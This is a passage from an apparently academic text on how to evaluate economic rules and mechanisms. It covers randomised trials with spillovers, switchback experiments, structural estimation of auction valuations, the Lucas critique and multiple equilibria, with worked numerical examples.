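In the Cournot example, a government that subsidised all four firms in some markets and none in others would compare profits of 289 and 256 and find the true effect of 33. Tossing one coin per market would also let it use all 1,600 markets, whereas tossing a coin for each firm would leave only about 200 markets with all or none of their firms subsidised.

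This trial would not show how the subsidy affects unsubsidised rivals, because the subsidised markets have none. This matters if the government can afford to subsidise only a quarter of the firms, but not if it will subsidise all of them or none.

### Varying the treated share

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran's two-stage design from 2008 covers both cases. The experimenter randomly assigns each market a treated share, then randomly selects that share of its agents for treatment. She still assumes that markets do not affect one another, but she needs no model of what happens inside them. The design identifies the direct and spillover effects at each share, and the global effect if some markets get a share of 0% and others 100%. With four firms per market and shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the government would observe all eight possible profits, whereas Demiroglu's simulations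 stopped at 75% and relied on extrapolation beyond that.

Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, show that the better a design can identify spillovers, the less power it has to detect average effects. With 200 markets, for example, cluster randomisation treats everyone in 100 markets and no one in the other 100, but a design with five equally common treated shares leaves only 40 markets at each of these extremes. If markets vary equally under both treatments, the standard error of a comparison between the extremes is about 60% larger with five shares. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, prove that without interference the best design is either cluster randomisation or the same treated share in every market, so spreading markets over several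 shares has no advantage.

### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used a two-stage design to test whether job counselling creates jobs or only changes who gets them. The French government paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per graduate, but three quarters of the fee depended on the graduate finding and keeping a job with a contract of more than six months.

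The researchers treated the areas served by 235 public employment offices as separate labour markets. They sorted the areas into 47 groups of five similar areas and, within each group, randomly assigned one area to each of the shares 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They then drew that share of the eligible graduates in each area to receive an offer, which the graduates could decline. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. The table shows the differences in the share with a stable job eight months later.

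| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Offered counselling, against others in the same areas | +2.5 |
| Not offered it in areas with the programme, against areas without | −2.1 |
| Offered counselling, against areas without the programme | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial within each area would have found the 2.5-point gain. Most of that gain came from the comparison group's losses, and the remaining 0.4 points are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 43% of the jobless graduates who received the offer enrolled. The rest faced stiffer competition without any help, which partly explains why the offer had so little net effect.

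The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow with the treated share. Crépon and colleagues think the trial may have been too small to show such a pattern. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the treated share from 25% to 75% treated only another 9.5% of them. Displacement also appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

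Other findings fit the idea that jobseekers were competing for a limited number of jobs. Displacement was strongest where work was scarce, and J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations, puts the loss in the most competitive job markets at 7.7 points. *Does job search assistance reduce unemployment?* (2019), which reports a Swedish experiment with a similar design, also found substantial displacement and concluded that it arose in the labour market rather than from stretched resources at the employment service.

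The French estimates also assume that the areas were separate. Only 17% of eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had moved to get it, and the results held when the researchers left out the region around Lille, where areas with and without the programme border each other. The trial could not measure losses among less educated jobseekers, so the total displacement may have been larger.

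### Cash transfers in Kenya

An ordinary trial would have overstated the benefit in France because the comparison group lost out. In rural Kenya the comparison group gained, and the borders between markets were much easier to cross. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studies a programme there in which the charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. At its peak, the money amounted to over 15% of annual output in the recipient villages.

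The study covered 653 villages. The transfers went to two thirds of the villages in 33 randomly chosen groups and to one third of the villages in the other 35 groups. In the villages chosen for transfers, every eligible household, about a third of all households, received the money.

About a year and a half after the transfers began, recipients were spending $339 more per year than they would have without the programme, and households that had received nothing were spending $335 more. Both gains were about 13%. These amounts are in dollars adjusted for local purchasing power, and the transfer was worth $1,871 in the same dollars. The recipients' spending raised local businesses' sales, and the businesses paid more in wages, much of which went to non-recipients. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50,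 though they had few surveys from the first months, when much of the spending probably took place.

A plain comparison of treated and control villages would have missed the gain to businesses. Annual business revenue per household was $30 lower in treated villages, with a standard error of $103. But the programme had raised revenue in both groups, by an estimated $322 in treated villages and $237 in control villages. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, and people spent their money across village borders.

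To deal with this, the researchers related each household's outcome to the amount of money that went to villages in two-kilometre-wide rings around it. A statistical criterion for choosing the number of rings nearly always selected only the innermost one. The estimates compare places with more and less money nearby, so they leave out any gain that spread evenly over the whole study area.

The same spillover can occur in auctions. After advertising exchanges moved to first-price rules, advertisers may have shifted spending to websites that had not yet switched. A trial that randomised websites would then overstate revenue under the old rules, because some of it would have moved from websites using the new ones.

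### Switching one market back and forth

A ride-hailing company that wants to test new fares in a large city may have no comparable city to use as a control. If it offers the new fares to half of the drivers, it also changes the earnings of the other half. It can instead run a switchback experiment, in which the whole city has the new fares at some times and the old fares at others. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how often to switch.

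The company divides the trial into periods, such as hours, and tosses a coin at fixed points to decide which fares apply until the next toss. Bojinov and colleagues make two main assumptions:

- Outcomes do not depend on future treatments.
- Outcomes depend on past treatments only up to m periods back. Statisticians call this lingering influence carryover.

The experiment then identifies the average difference between outcomes after m + 1 consecutive periods under the new fares and outcomes after m + 1 consecutive periods under the old ones. This equals the long-run effect only if people have finished adapting within m periods.

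Suppose that carryover lasts two periods and the trial lasts twelve. The design with the smallest worst-case variance has coin tosses before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. If they come up new, new, old, old, the city has the new fares in periods 1 to 6 and the old fares in periods 7 to 12. The analyst drops periods 1 and 2, which have too little history, and periods 7 and 8, which follow too soon after the switch. She weights each remaining outcome by the inverse of the probability of the assignments that could affect it. Periods 3, 4, 11 and 12 depend on one toss each and get a weight of 2, while periods 5, 6, 9 and 10 depend on two tosses each and get a weight of 4.

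If the company tossed more often, few outcomes would follow a long enough run of the same fares, and if it tossed less often, it would have too few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues simulated a trial with 120 periods, a two-period carryover and a true effect of 3. The variance of the estimate was 7.96 under their design and 10.22 with a toss in every period. Even under their design, the typical error was about 2.8, almost as large as the effect.

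Underestimating the carryover does more harm than overestimating it. In the same simulations, an analyst who assumed one period of carryover instead of the correct two got an average estimate of 2 instead of the correct 3. One who assumed three periods was right on average, but the variance rose to 11.92. To check the assumption, the company can run two trials designed for different lengths of carryover and see whether the estimates agree.

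A company with several cities can toss a separate coin for each city at every switching point, as *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes. This produces more comparisons in the same time, as long as the cities do not affect one another.

The assumption about future treatments is reasonable for passengers, who don't know the next hour's fare, but less so for agents who plan ahead. If sellers learn that a better auction format will return tomorrow, they can hold back their goods today.

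### How long a block should be

Bojinov and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, fades within one or two hours. Bidders adapt more slowly. Suppose the auction house switches between second-price and first-price rules, and Anna and Ben start each first-price block by bidding their valuations, then adapt at the same rate as before (λ = 0.2). The average effect measured over a block of L rounds is

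(1/3) × (1 − 0.8ᴸ) / (0.2 × L)

This gives 0.224 for blocks of 5 rounds and 0.082 for blocks of 20, although the long-run effect is zero.

Longer blocks reduce this bias, but fewer of them fit into a trial. Suppose the house has 200 rounds and splits the blocks equally between the formats. Suppose also that shifts in demand move a block's average revenue up or down by about 0.1, however long the block is. The overall error in the table is the root mean square error, which combines bias and random error.

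| Rounds per block | Number of blocks | Average measured effect | Standard error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.224 | 0.032 | 0.226 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.082 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

With blocks of 5 rounds, the house would be confident of a gain that does not last. Blocks of 20 cut the overall error by more than half, but blocks of 50 are no better, because the extra noise offsets the smaller bias. Keeping blocks of 20 and ignoring the first ten rounds of each works better. This lowers the average measured effect to 0.016, and the standard error stays at 0.063 if the noise comes mainly from shifts in demand rather than from individual auctions.

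Real bidders may remember how they bid in earlier blocks. If so, they will adapt further with every first-price block, but they may also carry low bids into the second-price blocks. If they keep bidding half their valuations there, second-price revenue is half its usual level, and the house measures a gain of 1/6 from the first-price format that would disappear if it stuck with either format.

Prices on one advertising platform took five weeks to settle. If each block had to last that long, forty blocks would take almost four years.

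### Enough markets, for long enough

An experimenter with many separate markets doesn't need to switch any of them between mechanisms. Suppose the house had ten salerooms, each with its own bidders, and kept five under each format for all 200 rounds. The average measured effect would be 0.008. If revenue varied between salerooms as much as it did between blocks, the standard error would be 0.063, the same as with ten blocks.

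Adding people to each market does little to reduce this error. Suppose a trial has 50 people per area, and 2% of the variation in outcomes is common to everyone in an area. If whole areas are assigned to treatment or control, the variance of the estimated effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times what it would be if outcomes were independent. A sample of 12,000 people then gives about as much information as 6,000 people with independent outcomes.

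With very few markets, even the clearest possible result is weak evidence of an effect. There are only 20 ways to choose three cities out of six, so if a treatment has no effect, all three treated cities will still do better than the other three in one trial out of 20.

Drawing larger boundaries to stop leakage worsens the shortage of units. The researchers in Kenya could have treated whole sublocations, the administrative areas above villages, but they would have had only 84 units instead of 653.

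A whole-market trial is the best evidence available when the rule would apply separately in many markets, few agents are active in more than one, and the trial lasts until behaviour has settled. The analyst then needs no theory of how agents choose their actions. The French trial came fairly close to meeting these conditions. It covered 235 labour markets, with surveys over 20 months, long enough to show that the counselled graduates' advantage had disappeared by the end of the first year.

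Britain's frequency-response market was at the other extreme. It was a single national market and slow to settle, so no practical randomised schedule could have shown the regulator in advance what the reform would do.

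## Inferring preferences by assuming equilibrium

When nobody can run an experiment, an analyst can forecast the effect of new rules from how agents behave under the old ones, using what economists call structural estimation. She assumes that their behaviour is an equilibrium, works out which preferences would make each observed action the agent's best choice, and computes how agents with those preferences would act under the new rules.

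The method relies on a chain of premises, which Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, set out formally:

- The analyst's model of what agents gain from each outcome is correct.
- The observed actions form an equilibrium, and so will the actions under the new rules.
- Only one set of preferences could have produced the observed actions.
- The new rules have only one equilibrium.
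- Preferences stay the same when the rules change.

If all of them hold, the forecast is right, given enough data. If any one fails, it can be badly wrong.

### From bids to valuations

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed how to recover valuations from first-price bids. Suppose n bidders have independent valuations from the same distribution. Let G(b) be the share of all bids at or below b, and let g(b) be the density of bids at b, meaning the share of bids per euro close to b. A bid of b beats one rival with probability G(b) and all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with valuation v expects to gain

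(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Raising the bid slightly has a benefit and a cost. The chance of winning rises at the rate (n − 1) × G(b)ⁿ⁻² × g(b), and each extra win is worth v − b. But the bidder also pays more whenever she would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. At the best bid, the benefit and the cost are equal. Dividing both by G(b)ⁿ⁻² and rearranging gives

v = b + G(b)/((n − 1)g(b))

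The valuation on the left is private, but the analyst can estimate everything on the right from recorded bids.

We can check the formula on Anna and Ben's auction. Their valuations are uniform between €0 and €100 and they bid half, so their bids are uniform between €0 and €50. In a record of 10,000 such bids, about 8,000 are at or below €40, and about 200 are within 50 cents of €40. So G(40) is 0.8, g(40) is 0.02, and with n = 2 the formula gives 40 + 0.8/0.02 = €80, which is Anna's true valuation. If the same record came from auctions with three bidders, a €40 bid would imply a valuation of only €60, because a bidder with more rivals shades her bid less.

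The online textbook *Structural Models of Auctions* calls the added term a markup. It is large where bids are sparse, because a bidder there can lower her bid without losing many auctions. Guerre and colleagues' estimator calculates a valuation for every recorded bid in this way and then estimates the distribution of these valuations. The estimator doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 bids instead of 10,000, only about 20 would be within 50 cents of €40. If there happened to be only 16, the estimated valuation would be €90. Analysts reduce this error by averaging over a wider range of bids.

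The formula also assumes that bidders are indifferent to risk and alike before they learn their valuations, and that the reserve price excludes nobody. *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models* (2014) uses the same benchmark and acknowledges that it is somewhat restrictive in practice. For example, a bidder who dislikes risk bids more to avoid losing the painting, so the formula overestimates her valuation.

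### Bids from a market that has not settled

The equilibrium assumption fails when bidders are still learning. If Anna and Ben adapt to first-price rules as slowly as in the earlier example (λ = 0.2), they bid 0.82 times their valuations after two rounds, so their bids are uniform between €0 and €82.

For these bids, G(b)/g(b) again equals b, so the formula doubles every bid. Since 2 × 0.82 = 1.64, it overstates every valuation by 64%. An analyst who used it to forecast revenue under second-price rules would predict 1.64 × €33.33 = €54.67, when the true figure is €33.33.

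She could not detect the mistake from any number of bids, because two bidders in equilibrium with valuations uniform between €0 and €164 would produce the same distribution of bids. She would need other evidence, such as the bids from earlier second-price auctions that Alcobendas and Zeithammer used to show that bidders for advertising space were shading too little.

How much harm the error does depends on the decision. If the house only wants to compare the two formats, the analyst would calculate the same equilibrium revenue for both, because both forecasts are 64% too high. The comparison is correct by luck. The error matters more if the house wants to set a reserve price in a second-price auction. When two bidders' valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, a reserve of r brings in

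1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³

on average, which is highest at r = 1/2. The best reserve is therefore half the highest possible valuation. The analyst would recommend €82 instead of €50 and forecast revenue of €68.33. The house would actually collect €27.06, less than the €33.33 it would get without any reserve.

One way to avoid the problem is to use only data from a period when behaviour has settled, as Doraszelski and colleagues did to estimate electricity firms' costs. Another is to assume less about what bidders know. In *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022), bidders know only the range of their rivals' bids and an average, rather than the whole distribution.

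That model can fit any set of bids that shows some dispersion, so a good fit does not show that it is right either. The paper tests it on highway contracts by checking how well the estimates predict bids that were not used to make them.

### Timber auctions

The United States Forest Service sold timber through both sealed-bid auctions and open auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Economists could therefore test a structural forecast against what happened. Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano (2011), in *Comparing Open and Sealed Bid Auctions*, found that sealed-bid auctions attracted more small bidders, sold more of the timber to them, and could also bring in more revenue.

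An example shows how a single change of auction format could have all three effects. Suppose a large company's valuation of a tract of forest is uniformly distributed between €0 and €100, and a small firm's between €0 and €50. In the open auction, each bidder stays in until the price reaches its valuation. In the sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder pays its own bid, and both bidders play their equilibrium strategies.

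| | Open auction | Sealed-bid auction |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm's chance of winning | 25% | 33% |
| Small firm's average gain | €4.17 | €4.85 |
| Average revenue | €20.83 | €22.95 |

The large company shades its sealed bid more heavily because its rival is weak, so the small firm sometimes wins a tract that the large company values more. If inspecting a tract costs each bidder €4.50, the small firm enters only the sealed-bid auction. The open auction then has a single bidder, who pays only the minimum price.

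Athey and her co-authors used a model of this kind, in which bidders decide whether to take part. According to Toulis and Parkes, they estimated valuations from the bids in one format and then calculated the bids in the other. This method assumes that the observed bids are in equilibrium and that the format doesn't affect valuations. The estimated model explained both the size and direction of the differences between the formats.

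Few structural forecasts are tested this way, because an analyst usually has data from only one set of rules. The result supports the premises for this market, where bidders are experienced and the formats are long established. It is weaker evidence for them in a market that has just changed its rules.

Athey and colleagues also used the model to assess how strongly the bidders competed. If bidders were secretly cooperating in open auctions, prices there would be lower than the model predicts for competing bidders, and the seller would have another reason to prefer sealed bids.

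### Preferences and decision rules

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that what an analyst needs to know depends on the policy question. An auction house that plans to keep its first-price rules can forecast next year's revenue from last year's bids, which are easier to observe than valuations. It needs to estimate valuations only if it may change the rules, because "bid half your valuation" is the best response to one particular mechanism.

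Robert Lucas applied the same reasoning to macroeconomic policy in 1976. The equations of an econometric model describe people's best decisions, and those decisions depend on the policy in force. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models" (quoted by Marcellino and Salmon). His argument became known as the Lucas critique.

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment in per cent is 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation). As long as inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, people expect 2%, and the data follow the line 6 − 0.5 × inflation. If a government permanently raises inflation to 6%, unemployment stays at the 3% this line predicts only while people still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment is back at 5%, and the line has moved up to 8 − 0.5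 × inflation.

Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, thinks the critique gave monetary economists the impression of a "mission impossible" and led many of them to other subjects. He still considers the critique constructive, because Lucas worked through three examples of how to do better, on inflation and unemployment, consumption, and investment.

Structural estimation avoids the problem if the quantities it recovers are policy-invariant, meaning they stay the same when the rules change. Valuations are better candidates than bids, but they can change too. Suppose a painting is worth €80 to Anna and she expects to gain €10 from bidding on a similar one next week. Losing today is then worth €10 to her, so her valuation today, the most she will pay, is €70. If the auction house changes the rules for all its auctions and her expected gain next week falls to €5, her valuation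 today rises to €75. An accurate estimate of €70 from the old auctions would then give the wrong forecast for the new ones.

### How much the critique matters in practice

The Lucas critique is a logical argument, but how far economic relationships shift when policy changes is an empirical question. One common test is to estimate an equation over a period in which policy changed and check whether its coefficients stayed the same. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, reports that such tests have been interpreted in sharply different ways.

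Glenn Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique had only modest empirical importance for models of monetary policy, and he thought it unlikely that weak tests had missed real shifts. Jesper Lindé, however, had argued in 2001 that in small samples the usual test cannot detect the critique even when it matters. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some forward-looking models, which should have been better protected against the critique, may be less stable across policy changes than older models that fitted the data better.

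Lindé's point limits what the reassuring results can show, since a weak test often misses a real change in the parameters. Even a powerful test would cover only past changes of policy. Invariance to an untried change remains a conjecture, as Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard pointed out in 1983. Estrella and Fuhrer's finding is a reason not to assume that a parameter is policy-invariant just because a theory describes it that way.

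Another reply is that many policy changes are too small to alter how people form expectations. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha made this argument about "modest" interventions in 2003. A central bank that sets its interest rate slightly above its usual level for a few months gives people little reason to think it has adopted a new policy, so the old relationships should still hold.

*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) describes when the reply fails. In these forecasts, the analyst replaces the central bank's past surprises with different ones and assumes that the economy responds as before. This assumption is least likely to hold when the new surprises are large, persistent and all in the same direction, because people would then conclude that the policy had changed.

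Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this problem with American data. They calculated the interest-rate path that would best have stabilised output and inflation over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. To follow it, the central bank would have had to surprise people by a large amount for several quarters in a row, and people would probably have started to expect this.

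Newer methods let the central bank announce its policy path in advance. This accounts for people's expectations, but it requires knowing how the economy responds to several distinct kinds of policy news. Announcing the path can also change which path is recommended. When Kitagawa and Martinalli treated their estimates as exact, the recommended path for an announced policy differed in shape and even in sign from the path for a series of surprises.

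For mechanisms, the modest-intervention argument applies to an auction house that raises its reserve price by 1% for a month. A switch from second-price to first-price rules is not a modest intervention, because it lowers Anna's best bid from €80 to €40.

### Mergers, experiments and models

Some economists distrust structural estimates because much of the answer can come from the model. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become more credible by relying on research designs based on experiments or natural events that resemble them. They criticised economists who used models to simulate the effects of company mergers, and preferred direct studies of how prices had changed after earlier mergers.

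The four-firm market illustrates their concern. Each firm has a unit cost of 20 and chooses how much to produce, and the price is 36. If two merge, the formula for the equilibrium price with three firms gives (100 + 60)/4 = 40. But the data might also come from four firms that each have a unit cost of 36 and undercut one another until the price equals that cost. A merger would then leave the price at 36. An analyst who sees only the price and the quantities cannot tell these markets apart, so her assumption about how firms compete determines whether she forecasts a rise of 4 or none. A good study of earlier mergers from four firms to three would show which forecast is right.

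Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied in the same year that past mergers are a good guide only to similar mergers. In the market with a unit cost of 20, a second merger would leave two firms and raise the price from 40 to 46.67, an increase of 6.67. A study of the earlier merger would have suggested an increase of 4. Predicting the second increase from the first takes a model. Nevo and Whinston also argued that structural work needs credible sources of variation as much as any other kind of work, so the two approaches complement each other.

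Their reply is strongest for changes of mechanism, because these often involve rules that the market has never used. But a model is not reliable just because the question requires one. Vansteenberghe traced seventy years of estimates of the Phillips curve and of central banks' responses to inflation, and found that later work repeatedly showed that supposedly structural coefficients held only under a particular model's assumptions.

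James Heckman, also writing in 2010, looked for common ground in what he called Marschak's maxim: an analyst often needs only some combination of preferences and other quantities, which is easier to estimate than each of them separately. For example, *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (2015) uses bids to bound the value that a first-price auction loses by giving the object to the wrong bidder. The method doesn't require inverting the bids to recover each bidder's valuation, but it can't be used to predict how much a seller would earn from a different format.

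### Allowing for small mistakes

Peysakhovich and colleagues designed a method to measure how much an estimate would change if an assumption were slightly wrong. Standard errors do not measure this, only how much the estimate might vary with a different sample.

The analyst measures an agent's mistakes by regret, the amount the agent gives up by not choosing the best action. A set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no agent's regret is greater than ε. The analyst first finds every set of valuations that makes the observed bids an ε-equilibrium under the old rules. For each set, she finds the ε-equilibria under the new rules, then reports the lowest and highest revenue across all of them. If ε = 0 and all the premises hold, the range shrinks to the usual single forecast.

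The range can be wide, as in Anna and Ben's first-price auction. Suppose ε is €1, about 6% of the €16.67 each of them gains on average per auction. If Anna's bid is δ euros away from her best one, she loses δ²/50 euros on average, so she can be up to €7.07 off without losing more than ε. Her bid of €40 is then consistent with any valuation between €65.86 and €94.14.

The new rules add more uncertainty. In a second-price auction, a bidder who bids Δ euros below her valuation loses about Δ²/200, so a bidder with a regret of €1 could bid €14.14 too little. The seller collects about €12 if valuations are at the bottom of their range and both bidders underbid by that much, and about €62 if valuations are at the top and both overbid by that much, compared with a standard forecast of €33.33.

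Peysakhovich and his co-authors found the same fragility in a simulation with 1,000 bids from a first-price equilibrium. Even a small ε gave bounds on revenue far wider than the standard errors. As in the electricity market, mistakes that cost each bidder very little can change revenue a lot.

The method also works when several sets of preferences fit the data. Consider three students who apply to three schools with one place each, under the immediate-acceptance procedure that Boston used. Each student gets 5 from her favourite school, 4 from her second choice and 0 from her last. Two of them list school A first and one lists school B first. These lists are an equilibrium if the third student prefers B, and also if all three prefer A. In the second case, she lists B because it gives her a certain 4, whereas listing A would give her a one-in-three chance at each school, worth 3 on average.

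Suppose the city now lets students choose in random order, so that no student can gain by misreporting. If all three prefer A, the total benefit stays at 9, and the third student stops misreporting. If the third student prefers B, everyone was already honest, and the average total falls from 10 to 9.67 because she sometimes chooses last and finds B gone. A standard estimation program would pick one of these explanations arbitrarily, whereas the bounds include both.

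Strategy-proof mechanisms do not guarantee precise inference either. Peysakhovich and colleagues compared two such mechanisms for groups of 11 people choosing a point on a line. One picks the median of the reported positions, and the other picks the average and charges each person for the effect of her report on everybody else.

Under the median rule, someone whose ideal point is 0.9 loses nothing by reporting 0.6 if the median is 0.5 either way. Once the analyst allows for small mistakes, he can therefore learn little about her preferences from her report. Under the other rule, the same misreport changes both the outcome and her payment and makes her worse off, so her report is more informative.

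No known algorithm can calculate the method's exact bounds quickly in every case. Peysakhovich and his co-authors use an approximate procedure that may not converge, and when it does, it may miss the true extremes. They also found that the results depended strongly on the range of valuations the analyst allows at the start.

A more basic limit is that the range is useful only if ε is small, and agents' mistakes may be large. Two rounds after the switch to first-price rules, when Anna and Ben bid 0.82 of their valuations, each gives up €4.16 per auction on average, about 41% of what they could earn. A bidder with a valuation of €100 gives up €12.49, so the analyst would have to set ε to at least that amount to include the true valuations. But a regret of €12.49 would also allow a bidder in the second-price auction to bid €50 below her valuation, and the resulting range of revenue would be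 too wide to help the house decide.

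## Several equilibria and repeated play

Even when agents never make mistakes, theory may predict several outcomes, because some rules, like those of Spence's job-market game, have more than one equilibrium.

### One rule, three effects

Suppose a government pays two firms €2 million each to build charging points for electric cars. Under a new rule, each firm would choose between two plug designs, H and L. Each would get €4 million if both chose H and €1 million if both chose L. If they chose differently, neither would get anything.

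Each firm does best by matching the choice it expects from the other, so both choosing H is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing L. In a third, called a mixed equilibrium, each firm chooses at random, picking H with probability 1/5 and L with probability 4/5. Either choice then earns a firm 0.8 on average (1/5 × 4 for H, 4/5 × 1 for L), so neither firm gains by changing its probabilities.

| Equilibrium | Each firm gets (€ million) | Effect of the new rule |
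|---|---|---|
| Both choose H | 4 | +2 |
| Both choose L | 1 | −1 |
| Mixed | 0.8 on average | −1.2 |

A firm's potential outcome under the new rule is undefined until the analyst adds a selection rule, which states which equilibrium occurs. The mixed equilibrium is fragile, because a firm should choose H if it thinks the chance of H is even slightly above 20%, and L if it thinks the chance is slightly below. But theory alone does not determine which of the other two equilibria occurs.

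An experiment measures a rule's effect only for the mix of equilibria that occurred in the experiment. Suppose the government tries the new rule on thousands of separate pairs of firms, and a share s of the pairs settle on H and the rest on L. The average effect is 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1. If officials visit every pair during the trial and recommend H, s might be 70%, and the trial would correctly measure an average gain of 1.1. If the government then introduces the rule by post and only 20% of pairs settle on H, the average firm loses 0.4.

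### Keeping the selection rule fixed

One response is to treat equilibrium selection as part of the causal mechanism. Menzel assumes that agents coordinate on an equilibrium without the experimenter's influence, so every causal statement is conditional on how they coordinate. Potential outcomes are then well defined, and the trial estimates them. But the estimate applies only where agents coordinate in the same way, and the government's visits and letters would not ensure that.

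Economists who forecast with structural models often make a similar assumption, that the same equilibrium occurs in the data and after the policy change (*A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, 2020). This is easier to defend for the many policies they study that change a variable by only 10% to 15% than for a new mechanism. Lee and Pakes (2009) point out in *Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting* that past data cannot show which equilibrium agents will choose in a situation they have never faced. Even in a familiar situation, the change itself may alter how they choose.

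### Reporting every equilibrium

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a selection rule can report the effect in each equilibrium, as Hammond and colleagues do for causal games. For the plug designs, the effects are −1.2, −1 and +2. Hammond and colleagues suggest checking whether a claim holds in every equilibrium or only in some, reporting the lowest and highest values, or putting probabilities on the equilibria. Equal odds on H and L would give an average gain of 0.5, but those odds would come from the analyst, not the data. Without probabilities, the analyst can't tell from these effects whether the new rule helps.

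Sometimes the equilibria differ in ways that don't matter for the decision. Suppose two firms, A and B, are deciding whether to open a shop in each of many towns. A firm alone in a town earns a profit drawn uniformly between €0 and €100,000, independently for each firm and town. A rival lowers that profit by €50,000. The firms know these figures, but the analyst does not.

In a quarter of the towns, both firms would earn more than €50,000 alone, so both enter. In another quarter only A would, so only A enters, and in another only B would, so only B enters. In the remaining quarter, either firm can make money alone but neither can if both enter. If firms don't choose at random, these towns have two equilibria, one with only A and one with only B. Now suppose the government pays €25,000 to each firm that enters.

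| Who serves the town | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 25% | 56.25% |
| Exactly one firm | 75% | 43.75% |
| Firm A alone | 25% to 50% | 18.75% to 25% |

The subsidy raises the share of towns with two shops by exactly 31.25 percentage points, whichever equilibria occur. That is enough for a government that wants to know the effect on competition. But the share of towns where firm A has the only shop could stay the same or fall by up to 31.25 points, so firm A can't predict how many monopolies it would lose.

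Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model of this kind incomplete because it predicts more than one outcome for some values of the underlying variables. Economists had usually added simplifying assumptions to remove the ambiguity, but Tamer showed that the model can contain enough information to estimate firms' payoffs without them. According to the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), assuming a rule for selecting among equilibria can noticeably change the estimates, and theory and data may give no reason to prefer one rule to another.

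In richer models, too, equilibria can agree more closely on how many firms enter than on which ones do. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) computed the effects of entry subsidies for 10,000 versions of a two-firm market that had several equilibria. Several equilibria remained in 86% of the versions after a small subsidy and in 53% after one four times as large. The stable equilibria usually agreed on how often both firms would be active but disagreed sharply on which firm would serve the market. *Multiple Treatments with Strategic Interaction* (2018) uses a similar regularity in the number of entrants, without imposing an equilibrium selection rule, to study questions such as how the entry of polluting companies affects local health.

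Multiple equilibria are only one source of uncertainty in real applications. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, also account for unobserved influences on payoffs, payoff estimates that the data narrow down only to a range, and sampling error. Their method produces a set of probability distributions over possible outcomes. It can handle changes to firms' payoffs, to the list of potential entrants, and even to the kind of equilibrium the analyst assumes. They applied it to airlines' decisions about which routes to serve, and the computation took less than an hour on consumer hardware.

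### Letting a learning process choose

Agents' past experience may lead them to one equilibrium. If each firm initially sees a 30% chance that the other will choose plug H, both choose H immediately and they gain 2 from the new rule. If both start at 10%, they choose L and lose 1. An analyst who knows the starting beliefs and how agents revise them therefore doesn't need a separate rule for selecting an equilibrium.

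Lee and Pakes tried this on a model of the banks in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, which compete partly through the number of cash machines they run. They supposed that two of the eight banks merged and that the cost of running a machine changed unexpectedly. There are 170,544 ways for the seven remaining banks to run up to 15 machines between them. At any given level of costs, at most three of these were equilibria, and no bank's number of machines differed by more than one from one equilibrium to another. Simply listing the equilibria therefore gave a fairly precise forecast.

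The economists then simulated how the banks would reach an equilibrium. In one version, each bank expected its rivals to repeat their last choice. In another, it expected their next choice to be a random draw from all their choices since the merger. For one set of costs, the equilibrium with the most machines occurred in 33% of runs in the first version and 90% in the second. Without evidence on how the agents learn, choosing a learning model can therefore be as arbitrary as choosing a selection rule.

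The equilibria were close together because the banks already differed in size, location and services. If the seven banks had been identical, they could have swapped places in any equilibrium, and rearranging them in one of the equilibria would have given at least 210 equilibria.

### Strangers and lasting partners

A game that has only one equilibrium when played once can have many when played repeatedly. Suppose an online marketplace sets the prices of two competing sellers, and each earns €7 a day. The marketplace is considering letting each seller choose between a high and a low price.

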